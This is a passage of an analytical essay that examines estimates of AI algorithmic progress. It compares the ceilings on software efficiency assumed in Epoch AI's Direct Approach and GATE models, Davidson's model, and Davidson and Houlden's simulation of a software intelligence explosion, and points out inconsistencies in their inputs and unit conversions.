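Measured in FLOP, the gain from software is even smaller. Nanochat trains for three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 4e19 FLOP if the chips run at half their maximum speed. GPT-2 took 1.9e21 FLOP, so the reduction is roughly 45-fold, or 1.6 OOMs in seven years. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold figure for GPT-2, but it uses a different measure of performance, and they describe it as a fall in training time, which faster chips would also shorten.

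| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 1e19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 0.2 |
| Nanochat and GPT-2, by FLOP | One pair of models, 2019–2026 | 1.7× | 0.2 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Known innovations with growing compute, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 0.4 |
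| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6× | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI's review | Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 1.0 |

Four OOMs of progress would take 20 years at the lowest of these rates and 4 years at the highest. The low estimates are for small models and leave out post-training, so they miss some of the most important recent work. Ho estimates that early reasoning models alone improved performance on some benchmarks as much as using about 10 times the training compute would have, though they also cost more to run. Patel and Han add that many improvements to model design were valuable because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at 1e19 FLOP can't detect.

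Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered the data argument by pointing out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could find better datasets by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. AI can also write new data and build new practice environments, so the supply of training data is less limited than the web. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, and how far it can replace new human text is probably the most important question their experiment leaves open. If synthetic data works well, the fact that past progress came mostly from data doesn't imply a low ceiling.

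### Small contests and older fields

Saturation should be easiest to see where the task stays fixed and people publish every improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. They cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 3 minutes by January 2025, a 15-fold improvement in under eight months. Over the next nine months they cut it by only about another fifth.

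The apparent levelling off probably means that the easy gains had gone. But the contest measures time, so it mixes learning efficiency with how well the code uses the chips. Byrnes mentions that one 9% gain came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. The contest also fixes the training data, which rules out the largest source of gains that Patel and Han found. And progress may slow because contestants lose interest.

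Linear programming, a mathematical method for planning things like factory output and delivery routes, has a much longer record of measured progress. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of successive versions of one commercial program, which became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, or about 2.7 times faster each year. They found the same rate for language models. From around 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made linear programming software only 9 times faster, or about 12% a year.

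Over the same two decades, researchers also learned to solve many problems that had been out of reach. In one recent benchmark, 62% of the problems went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. That is a speed-up of at least 800-fold, of which hardware contributed a factor of about 20. Someone who timed only the old problems would have missed these gains and might have concluded that the field was close to its ceiling. Progress on old tasks can therefore slow while progress on harder ones continues. Similarly, the downward limit for AI may be much closer than the upward one.

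The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, spent more than a decade refining hand-written rules for judging positions. In 2020 they added a small neural network to do this, and the program became much stronger in a single release. Even if the hand-written rules were approaching a ceiling, the same computer could play better chess with a different method.

Ho and colleagues report that algorithmic progress in computer science has often been equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years, but that some fields stagnate while others improve quickly. Because other fields show no common pattern, forecasters can't simply look up how many orders of magnitude a typical field gains before it levels off.

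### Does a gain of 4 OOMs predict another 4?

Software efficiency has improved by about 4 orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI's *GATE* uses a rule of thumb to infer that another 4 are more likely than not.

A simple argument gets close to this rule. Suppose that AI software is equally likely to be at any point on the path from its 2014 level to the ceiling, measured in OOMs. There is then a 50% chance that it is still in the first half, with at least as much progress ahead as behind. More generally, after a gain of G OOMs, the chance of at least R more is G/(G + R). With G at 4, the chances are:

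- 80% for at least 1 more OOM
- 50% for at least 4
- 25% for at least 12
- 19% for at least 17

So the argument implies a 50% chance of another 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and calling that "more likely than not" requires further evidence. The argument also barely constrains the ceiling, since the middle 80% of possibilities runs from 0.4 to 36 more OOMs.

The answer also depends on the choice of G. AI software predates 2014, and an earlier starting date would predict more remaining progress. At small scales, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for less than 2 OOMs, which would give even odds on less than 2 more. Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year would give 12 OOMs if it applied to every year from 2014 to 2026, though Ho doubts that progress was always that fast. Much of the historical gain also came while compute was growing, so it is a weak basis for predicting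 what developers could achieve with fixed chips.

### A steady trend can hide a ceiling

The lack of an obvious slowdown in progress is only weak evidence that the ceiling is far away. Suppose efficiency rises by 0.4 OOMs a year at first, and by 0.4 × (1 − f²) OOMs a year once it has covered a fraction f of the distance to the ceiling. A third of the way there, f² is one-ninth, so progress has slowed by only 11%.

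The table shows where software would be after ten years under different ceilings.

| Ceiling, in OOMs above the start | OOMs gained in ten years | OOMs left | Gain per year by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | No limit | 2.5× |
| 24 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 2.4× |
| 12 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 2.3× |
| 8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.1× |
| 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8× |
| 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6× |

If the ceiling were 12 OOMs, software would be about a third of the way there after ten years, and only a factor of 1.4 behind a trend with no ceiling. Measurements are far too rough to detect this gap, since Ho and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 8 OOMs in ten years. Even if the ceiling were 6 OOMs and only 2.5 remained, the annual gain would be 1.8 times, which is at the lower edge of their interval.

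The formula is an assumption, and progress would slow earlier or later on other curves. If the slowdown were proportional to f, progress would be a third slower at the same point, which would still be hard to detect. On a standard S-shaped curve, progress would still be speeding up, because such curves are steepest at the halfway point.

Changes in research effort also make the trend harder to interpret. Far more people and compute go into AI research now than in 2014, so a steady trend could mean that each improvement is getting harder to find. Estimates of r therefore have to correct for growing effort. Progress could also slow because funding or compute stopped growing, even if the ceiling were still many OOMs away.

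A steady trend is evidence against a very low ceiling. In the last row of the table, with 1.3 OOMs left, the annual gain has dropped to 1.6 times, well below the central estimates for frontier models. But we can't use a steady trend to tell whether the ceiling is 4 or 20 OOMs away.

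## Ceilings set by poll and judgement in forecasting models

Measurements can't distinguish a ceiling of 4 OOMs from one of 20, but anyone who simulates AI progress over several decades still has to choose one. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) shows that without a ceiling, software efficiency goes to infinity in a finite time, even on fixed chips, if AI does the research and r is above 1. Davidson adds that in practice the returns to research would worsen before then, but the modeller has to decide at what point.

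### A poll of Epoch AI's researchers

In 2023 Epoch AI published a model of when developers might train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model uses Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which extrapolates a scaling law to estimate how much compute a language model needs before a human judge struggles to tell its work from an expert's. The model then projects spending, chips and algorithms to estimate when together they will meet that requirement.

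In the projection, algorithms improve by a steady number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year until they near a limit, defined as the largest possible gain over 2023. Epoch AI set the limit by polling its own staff and expressed the result as a lognormal distribution. This means that the natural logarithm of the number of OOMs follows a bell curve, here with a mean of 1.65 and a standard deviation of 0.656. The median is therefore e^1.65, or 5.2 OOMs, a gain of about 160,000-fold. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2.2 to 12 OOMs.

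A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so the average of 6.5 OOMs is higher than the median. The distribution gives a 34% chance that the ceiling is below 4 OOMs and a 4% chance that it is above 16.

Polls also supplied four other inputs, including how much slower progress towards transformative AI would be than progress in image recognition. At first a poll supplied the yearly rate of algorithmic progress too, but in July 2023 Epoch AI replaced it with a rate measured on image classifiers. Epoch AI could not do the same for the ceiling, because nobody has measured it.

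Progress since 2023 has used up some of the headroom and ruled out the lowest answers in the poll. If efficiency has grown 10-fold a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's 2026 review, it has gained 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in three years. The fifth of the polled distribution that lies below 3 OOMs would then already be wrong. The median of the rest is 6.1 OOMs, which leaves 3.1 OOMs from 2026. At the slower rate of 0.4 OOMs a year, the same calculation leaves 4.1 OOMs.

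### GATE's default of 10,000

Epoch AI's later economic model, *GATE*, also needs a ceiling. The paper justifies including one by citing textbook problems whose best known algorithms already match a lower bound, but these examples don't support any particular value for the ceiling.

Epoch AI considered three rough arguments for the ceiling's value. The ImageNet calculation gave about 10 OOMs, the comparison with a human lifetime of learning gave 12, and the rule that a trend will probably continue for as long as it has already lasted gave 4. These average nearly 9, but Epoch AI chose the trend rule's 4 as the default and used the other two estimates only to inform the range of plausible values.

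That choice is easy to defend against the ImageNet calculation, which uses the wrong value of n, but harder to reconcile with the trend rule. Epoch AI gives a probability of more than 50% that progress will continue for another 4 OOMs, so its median for the ceiling should be above 4 OOMs. The default is therefore slightly cautious even compared with the trend rule, which is the most cautious of the arguments.

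The range also differs between the paper's table, which has 50 to 1e8 (1.7 to 8 OOMs), and the online documentation, which has 100 to 1e12 (2 to 12 OOMs). (A heading in the paper gives the default as 1e5, but this is probably a slip, since the table and the documentation both have 1e4.) The paper's top end may be lower because its table defines the ceiling as the best that the current deep learning paradigm allows, while the documentation defines it as the best that any AI algorithm allows. Ord's list of ceilings implies that these two ceilings could be far apart.

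GATE's online version lets users change a parameter only within its permitted range. If the range for the ceiling stops at 1e8, a user who agrees with Davidson and Houlden can't enter their midpoint of 11 OOMs.

In GATE, software alone could automate the whole economy if the ceiling on software efficiency were 12 OOMs, but not at the default of 4. The model's default requirement for automating every task is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. Letting AI systems think for longer can reduce this by up to 2.5 OOMs, to 10^34, which is 8.3 OOMs above the largest training run at the start of 2025. With the default ceiling, software can supply at most 4 of those 8.3 OOMs, and more physical compute has to supply the rest.

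### Davidson's 12 OOMs

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, built at Open Philanthropy, estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Open Philanthropy's summary gives a median of about three years. It also gives Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, which is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

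According to Epoch AI, Davidson took the software limit to be the 12 OOMs between this figure and a human lifetime of learning. Unlike the ceilings in the Direct Approach and GATE, this is a downward limit and excludes any gains beyond the brain's efficiency.

GATE also has a later starting year, 2025, whereas Davidson's 12 OOMs start from 2020 algorithms. At the 0.4 OOMs a year that Epoch AI cites for language models, software gained 2 OOMs from 2020 to 2025, so the same ceiling would be 10 OOMs above the 2025 level. Epoch AI used 12 as the top of GATE's range without subtracting this gain.

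| Model | Starting point | Central value, OOMs | Range, OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | 2023 software | 5.2 | 2.2 to 12 | Staff poll |
| GATE, paper | 2025 software | 4 | 1.7 to 8 | Judgement from three arguments |
| GATE, documentation | 2025 software | 4 | 2 to 12 | Judgement from three arguments |
| Davidson's 2023 model, by Epoch AI's account | 2020 software | 12 | Not given | Human lifetime of learning |
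| Davidson and Houlden | ASARA | 11 | 6 to 16 | Brain comparison plus itemised gains |

In his report, Davidson explains that the limit matters so much when r is above 1 because software could then improve by many orders of magnitude and approach physical limits within months of the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive tasks.

### How software slows down near the ceiling

A model also needs a rule for how progress slows as software approaches the limit. The Direct Approach and GATE use very different rules.

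In the Direct Approach, v is how efficient software would be without a ceiling and l is the ceiling, both as multiples of the starting level. Actual efficiency is

l × (1 − e^(−v/l)).

While v is much smaller than l, efficiency is almost exactly v, so the ceiling has no visible effect. When v reaches a tenth of l, growth is only 5% slower than it would be without the ceiling. When v equals l, efficiency is at 63% of the ceiling, and growth is 42% slower and soon afterwards stops.

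GATE instead multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance that remains, measured in OOMs:

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀),

where S is current efficiency, S₀ is efficiency at the start and S_max is the ceiling. The fraction begins at 1 and falls with every gain. A quarter of the way to the ceiling, growth is a quarter slower.

Suppose the ceiling is 4 OOMs and efficiency would otherwise grow by a steady 0.4 OOMs a year. The table gives efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

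| Years | No ceiling | Direct Approach rule | GATE rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| 7.5 | 1,000 | 952 | 129 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 6,321 | 338 |
| 12.5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 714 |
| 20 | 100 million | 10,000 | 2,875 |

After ten years, software under the Direct Approach rule is 19 times as efficient as under GATE's, even though both rules start at the same rate and have the same ceiling of 4 OOMs. GATE's rule takes 30 years to reach the level that the Direct Approach rule reaches in 10, and would need a ceiling of about 39 OOMs to match it after ten years. Over a decade, the shape of the slowdown can therefore matter more than any disagreement about the ceiling.

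Neither rule comes from data. If software gained 4 OOMs between 2014 and 2025 and has 4 left, it had 8 left in 2014, so GATE's rule by itself would have halved the growth rate over those years. Measured progress shows no such slowdown. Growing research effort could have hidden it, but only if the effort offset the slowdown almost exactly. The Direct Approach rule fits steady past progress without that assumption. Its weakness is the sudden stop, which would require researchers to keep finding improvements at full speed until almost none were left.

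Davidson's model produces the slowdown by lowering r towards zero, at least for chips, as the technology nears its physical limits. Each doubling then takes more research than it would at a constant r. Like GATE's rule, this slows progress before the limit is close, but a large enough increase in research can partly offset it.

Apart from imposing a ceiling, *GATE* slows software progress by making each efficiency gain harder to find than the last, and only more research spending can compensate. With the documentation's default values, and ignoring the ceiling, keeping the growth rate constant while efficiency rises 10,000-fold would take about 1,600 times as much spending, or $8 trillion a year instead of $5 billion. The paper uses a larger exponent for this growing difficulty, which would require spending to rise more than a billionfold. Software progress would become very slow long before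 the ceiling had much effect. Software can therefore level off in a GATE simulation without being close to its ceiling.

### What can a staff poll show?

Epoch AI's researchers study algorithmic progress professionally, so their opinions deserve more weight than a layperson's. But people learn to estimate well mainly by finding out when they were wrong, and nobody has yet seen AI software reach its ceiling.

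The published poll is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's report doesn't include the number of respondents, their individual answers or their reasons. The range of 2 to 12 OOMs could mean that each person was very unsure, or that confident people disagreed. Colleagues who read and discuss the same papers are likely to share mistakes, and averaging their answers wouldn't remove them.

The question was ambiguous. The report describes the limit as the largest possible "performance multiple" relative to 2023. Respondents might have differed on whether to estimate the downward or the upward limit, and some might have considered only neural networks.

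An itemised estimate also relies on people's guesses, but others can check it, which is how a forum reader found the addition mistake in Forethought's list. A poll gives readers only a total to accept or reject. However, people who estimate a total directly avoid the overestimate that comes from multiplying seven optimistic guesses together.

The two methods gave very different estimates, even from similar starting points. When Davidson and Houlden start before ASARA, from software roughly comparable to the Direct Approach's 2023 baseline, their range is 9 to 19 OOMs, with a midpoint of 14. The polled distribution gives only a 7% chance of 14 OOMs or more, and a 20% chance of 9 or more. Epoch AI's researchers and Forethought's therefore disagreed about the ceiling itself.

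A default value needs even less support than a poll, because it only gives users a starting point. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not as its own predictions. The Direct Approach report has a similar warning. The default of 10,000 is reasonable as a setting that users can edit, but citing it as Epoch AI's finding about the limits of software would be a mistake.

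### How a number gets from one model to the next

Modellers usually reuse some inputs from earlier work. In GATE, each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields 5.2 doublings of chip performance per dollar, a figure Epoch AI took directly from Davidson. GATE's training requirement, like Davidson's, goes back to Cotra's 2020 report.

The top of the documentation's range for software depends on Carlsmith's judgement about the brain, the lifetime estimate that other forecasters built on it, and Davidson's guess at what 2020 algorithms would need. Each step was a sensible use of the best figure available, but a reader who sees only "100 to 1e12" cannot tell how many guesses went into the upper figure.

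The same thing happened to a discount on the speed of progress. Cotra argued that researchers improve faster on a benchmark such as ImageNet, where they get quick feedback, than they would on something nobody has built before. Davidson calculated r = 2.5 for software from image recognition, then halved it to 1.25 to stay consistent with Cotra. In his model, this delays AI that can do all cognitive tasks by about three years. GATE's initial growth rate includes a similar reduction. Its software efficiency doubles every 16 months, while the more recent studies it cites found doubling times of 8 or 9 months. The Direct Approach took its discount from a poll, and the median answer slowed progress by about a third. All three models assume slower progress than was measured, but they are not three separate pieces of evidence for caution.

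GATE's default for r in software is 1.25, the same as Davidson's, but Epoch AI based it on its own later study of several kinds of software. Davidson described the numbers in that part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The models share contributors as well as numbers. According to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran its simulations. Jaime Sevilla and Eduardo Infante Roldán worked on that code and later on GATE.

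The median polled ceiling, adjusted from 2023 to 2025, is 3.5 to 4.4 OOMs, depending on how fast software improved in those two years. GATE's default of 4 falls within that range. But both figures come from the same organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be.

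## How the assumed ceiling changes a simulated software-only intelligence explosion

GATE and the Direct Approach cover decades in which companies keep buying chips, so the software ceiling is one of several things that can slow progress. Davidson and Houlden simulate a simpler case, in which a company deploys ASARA and from then on its compute stays constant and only its software improves. They ask how many years of ordinary AI progress would fit into the first year.

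### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that the feedback loop of AI improving AI software could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The later paper estimates how fast and how far a software intelligence explosion would go.

Let S be the level of software, L the research labour that AI supplies and C the compute for experiments. Software then improves at the rate

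dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β),

where a is a constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

C is fixed, and L is proportional to S because better software means more AI labour. Substituting these and dividing by S gives a software growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). Doubling time is inversely proportional to growth rate, so each doubling of S multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β−λα).

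The authors write p for λα and r for λα/β. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^p, and r is the returns to software research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since β = p/r, the rule becomes

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

With r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, the exponent is −0.05, and each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. With r = 0.8 and the same p, each doubling takes 5.3% longer than the one before.

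In this model, software has "doubled" when it has improved by an amount as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI. Gains in ability also count, and are converted into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. S is therefore in units of labour rather than training efficiency, which affects the size of the ceiling below.

If r is below 1, progress doesn't accelerate, but the loop still speeds up research. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* models this case with compute still growing. The loop's contribution is then proportional to 1/(1 − r), which is 2 at r = 0.5 and 5 at r = 0.8. With his quick guesses for the inputs, software progress is 3.3 times as fast as before automation, and overall AI progress is 2.1 times as fast.

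### The ceiling slows progress from the start

If r stayed above 1, software would become infinitely good in a finite time. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by lowering r by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. With N doublings of headroom and a starting value r₀, the value after n doublings is

r = r₀ × (1 − n/N).

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. This happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings, where r₀ is the initial value of r. That fraction is one sixth for r₀ = 1.2 and three fifths for r₀ = 2.5.

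Even a distant ceiling therefore affects progress early. If ASARA has 11 orders of magnitude of headroom and r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates for less than 2 of them and slows over the rest.

The straight-line decline in r is a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might stay steady until software is within 1 OOM of the ceiling, or they might worsen much earlier because there is too little compute for large experiments. In the forum discussion of their paper, Davidson suggested the rule may be too optimistic when r starts high. If r starts at 4 and the ceiling is 15 OOMs away, progress in the model accelerates for the first 11 OOMs, but r could easily fall below 1 after a few.

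### Where the other inputs come from

The simulation draws four inputs at random, many times over:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Headroom, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The headroom ranges from 6 to 16 OOMs, based on the brain comparison and the itemised gains, with all values in that range equally likely. Davidson and Houlden count 1 OOM as a year of progress because effective compute for training has recently grown about 10-fold a year. The other inputs are log-uniform, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

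Forethought surveyed five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would initially be about 10 times as fast, or 28 times as fast when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. Researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* about working with less compute gave answers that imply a factor of 21. The growth equation gives 15, since 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The median initial speed-up of 8 is deliberately lower than all of these estimates, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time ASARA arrives.

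The value of p has less support. It is the product of α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, and the authors say they know of no good evidence for λ.

They estimate r in six steps:

| Step | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Epoch AI's estimate for training image classifiers | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also allows more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
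| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse before ASARA arrives | 1.2 |

The 9/16 is the ratio of the halving times in the two studies of image classifiers described earlier, 9 months in Epoch AI's and 16 in OpenAI's.

Without the multiplication by 2, the same steps end at about 0.6, which is too low for the median case to accelerate. The factor is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. It implies that 10 times as much effective training compute makes AI researchers about 4 times as productive. On the forum, Davidson tried another method, based on how much more the best researchers achieve than average ones, and got only 2.2 times. He thought part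 of the gap arose because the two calculations measure different things.

Using runtime efficiency alone, which avoids converting ability into copies, the paper estimates r at 1 to 2 before any discount for fixed compute. Epoch AI's estimates of r for runtime efficiency in other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for a group of problem-solving programs, with linear programming at 1.1.

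The final range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, implies a 58% chance that it starts above 1. But even a precise estimate of r would apply only to the progress it was estimated from. Ord shows that returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one already knows how returns will change later, which the ceiling determines in this model.

### The median case by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The median headroom is 11 years of progress, or 44 doublings at the recent rate of four a year. There are reasons to use 88 instead, explained below, so it's worth running the simulation with both.

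With 44 doublings, the first takes 0.375 months and the second takes 0.375 × 2^(−0.05) = 0.362. By then r has dropped from 1.2 to 1.2 × 43/44 = 1.173, so the next exponent is −0.044 and the third doubling takes 0.351 months. Continuing in this way gives the following:

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed, headroom 44 | Days for the next doubling | Months elapsed, headroom 88 | Days for the next doubling |
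|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 10 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 17 | 6.1 | 9 |
| 26 | 12.0 | 41 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 35 | 68 | 1,020 | 11.7 | 17 |

The simulation produces about 26 doublings in the first year with the nearer ceiling and about 35 with the further one, so twice the headroom adds only about a third to the first year's progress. The two runs are nearly the same for three months but diverge widely later. The run with less headroom takes more than five and a half years to reach the 35 doublings that the other reaches in one.

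Neither run looks much like an explosion. The pace of progress peaks at 1.16 times its starting value with 44 doublings of headroom and at 1.33 times with 88. Steady progress at eight times the recent pace would have brought 32 doublings in the year, and the company ends the run with 44 doublings of headroom having achieved fewer than that. Almost all of the gain over today's pace comes from the initial eightfold speed-up.

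Higher returns make the ceiling far more important. The next table keeps p and the initial speed-up at their medians and counts the doublings in the first year:

| r at the start | Headroom of 44 | Headroom of 88 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 26 | 35 | Infinite after 11 months |
| 2.5 | 43 | 83 | Infinite after 3.2 months |

When r is 0.8, software is still far from either ceiling at the end of the year, and doubling the headroom adds 2 doublings to the year's progress. When r is 2.5, software almost reaches the ceiling in both runs, so doubling the headroom nearly doubles the year's progress.

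The initial speed-up changes only the timescale. If ASARA made research 16 times as fast instead of 8, the company would go through the same sequence of doublings in half the time. With a large speed-up, the ceiling can therefore start to limit progress within a year, even when r is modest.

### Results of the full simulation

Davidson and Houlden report the chance that at least 3 or at least 10 years of AI progress happen in a short period. A year of AI progress means the progress that hardware and software together produce in a year at recent rates. They assume software has supplied half of that progress, so 3 years of AI progress from software alone requires 6 years of software progress.

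| Version of the model | 3+ years in one year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in one year | 10+ years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual approach to ASARA | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The paper rounds the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warns against trusting more than one digit. For scale, it notes that about three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Fitting 30 years of progress into one would take about 30 orders of magnitude of headroom or a new kind of AI that improves without large gains in effective compute.

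Holding compute constant makes these results conservative. On the forum, Davidson estimated that continued growth in compute would add six to twelve months of progress to the first year.

The retraining version accounts for the time needed to train each new generation of AI. When progress becomes twice as fast, training runs have to take half as long, and the company uses one doubling of software to shorten them. With r at 2.5, the pace then doubles after every 6.6 doublings of software instead of every 5.6. The results hardly change, partly because training runs can become longer again as progress slows, which softens the slowdown.

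The third version starts before ASARA and lets AI's contribution to research grow over five years, while compute rises about 4,000-fold. The chance of 10 years of progress in one year is 32%, up from 17% in a comparison run of the main model. The increase comes from the inputs chosen to match the earlier start, a median r of 1.7 and 3 more years of headroom, rather than from the gradual approach. Davidson said on the forum that this version would have given a slower explosion with the original inputs.

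### How many doublings are in a year?

The conversions printed in Davidson and Houlden's paper can't produce the 18%. If software doubles every 3 months and supplies half of AI progress, one year of AI progress equals 8 doublings of software. A footnote converts headroom at 4 doublings a year, so the maximum of 16 years would be 64 doublings, enough for only 8 years of AI progress. No draw could reach 10 years, however high r was.

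The published results fit a conversion of 8 doublings per year of headroom, which gives a range of 48 to 128 doublings and a median of 88. A forum reader of Davidson and Houlden's paper set r to 3.6 in the online version of the model, so that returns would rarely limit progress, and got 10 years of progress in one year about 60% of the time. This matches the share of the headroom range that lies above 10 years, so in the simulation, 10 years of headroom leaves room for 10 years of AI progress.

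The reported 57% is much closer to what the conversion of 8 gives at a constant r of 1, where the initial speed-up has to exceed 6, as it does in 60% of draws. The other way to match the numbers is for the simulation to have used 4 doublings for both conversions without accounting for software supplying only half of progress. In that case, 3 years of progress would be 12 doublings, and the speed-up would only have to exceed 3, as it does in 85% of draws.

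The likely explanation is that the footnote counts doublings of effective training compute, while the simulation counts doublings of labour. By the paper's estimate, one doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to about two doublings of labour. The footnote's 44 doublings therefore become 88 in the simulation, and the right-hand run in the table of the median case is therefore comparable to the published results. That run gives 4.4 years of AI progress in the first year, compared with 3.2 in the run with 44 doublings.

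A smaller discrepancy is that the paper calculates years of headroom from 10-fold growth a year, but 4 doublings is 16-fold. Eleven OOMs is 36.5 doublings of training efficiency, or 73 of labour instead of 88. At 16-fold a year, ten years of progress would need 12 OOMs of headroom instead of 10. Only 40% of the range from 6 to 16 lies above 12, compared with 60% above 10, so the 18% should probably be about a third lower.

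### How much does the ceiling matter?

When the same forum reader removed the ceiling, the chance of 10 years of progress in one year rose from 18% to about 60%, which is roughly the chance that r starts above 1. The chance of 3 years of progress in one year rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

In another run, the reader kept the ceiling but held r constant until software reached it, and the chance of 10 years was 33%. The ceiling alone therefore lowers the chance from about 60% to 33%, and the gradual decline in r roughly halves that, to 18%. The paper has no data on the shape of this decline.

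Davidson tested a higher ceiling after the error in the itemised list was found. He raised the maximum software gain beyond the brain from 10 OOMs to 16, so total headroom ranged from 6 to 22 OOMs. The chance of 3 years of AI progress barely changed. The chance of 10 years of progress rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. He said he had probably understated the uncertainty about the limits.

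Lower ceilings have the opposite effect. The corrected total of about 8 OOMs from earlier would allow at most 8 years of progress even under the paper's generous conversion, so ten years of progress in one year would be impossible for any value of r. If ASARA had only 4 OOMs of headroom, the size of GATE's default, the median run would still bring 22 doublings, or 2.8 years of progress, in its first year. Whether a very fast year would follow ASARA depends more on the initial speed-up and r than on the ceiling. The ceiling matters mainly for whether that year could bring a decade of progress or more.

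### The ceiling also lowers r

The simulation draws r and the headroom independently, but the median r already depends on an assumed ceiling. In the last step of their estimate, Davidson and Houlden assume that software is currently about 10 OOMs from the ceiling. If r falls from 1.7 to zero over those 10 OOMs, it falls by 0.17 per OOM. They expect about 3 OOMs of progress before ASARA, so they lower r from 1.7 to 1.2.

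A ceiling 10 OOMs above current software would be only 7 OOMs above ASARA, not the 11 in the median case. For 11 OOMs to remain, the ceiling has to be 14 OOMs away now, and r would fall only to 1.34. The table applies the same correction across the range:

| Headroom from ASARA, OOMs | r consistent with that headroom | OOMs of accelerating progress | Same, with r fixed at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.13 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
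| 11 | 1.34 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.43 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

A high ceiling thus allows more software progress both by leaving more room for improvement and by keeping returns higher when ASARA arrives. Because the simulation draws these two inputs independently, it understates how much its results depend on the ceiling. The version with a gradual approach to ASARA avoids this problem because r starts at 1.7 and falls during the run.

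### A limit on speed

The simulation sets no minimum doubling time, so doublings can become implausibly short. With r at 2.5 and 88 doublings of headroom, software at its fastest doubles every 3.6 hours, about 600 times the recent pace. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated a much lower maximum of around 100 times the recent pace.

If the pace is capped at 100 times the recent rate, no doubling can take less than about 22 hours. With this cap, the same run completes 52 doublings in the first four months instead of 78, or 6.5 years of AI progress instead of nearly 10. With or without the cap, it reaches 83 doublings by the end of the year, because it spends most of the year on the last few doublings below the ceiling, each of which takes weeks or months.

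## Whether research on fixed compute could reach the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of compute for experiments. If that is wrong, research could become very slow before it achieves most of the possible efficiency gains. The distance to the ceiling, whether 6 or 16 orders of magnitude, would then matter little.

### A maximum pace

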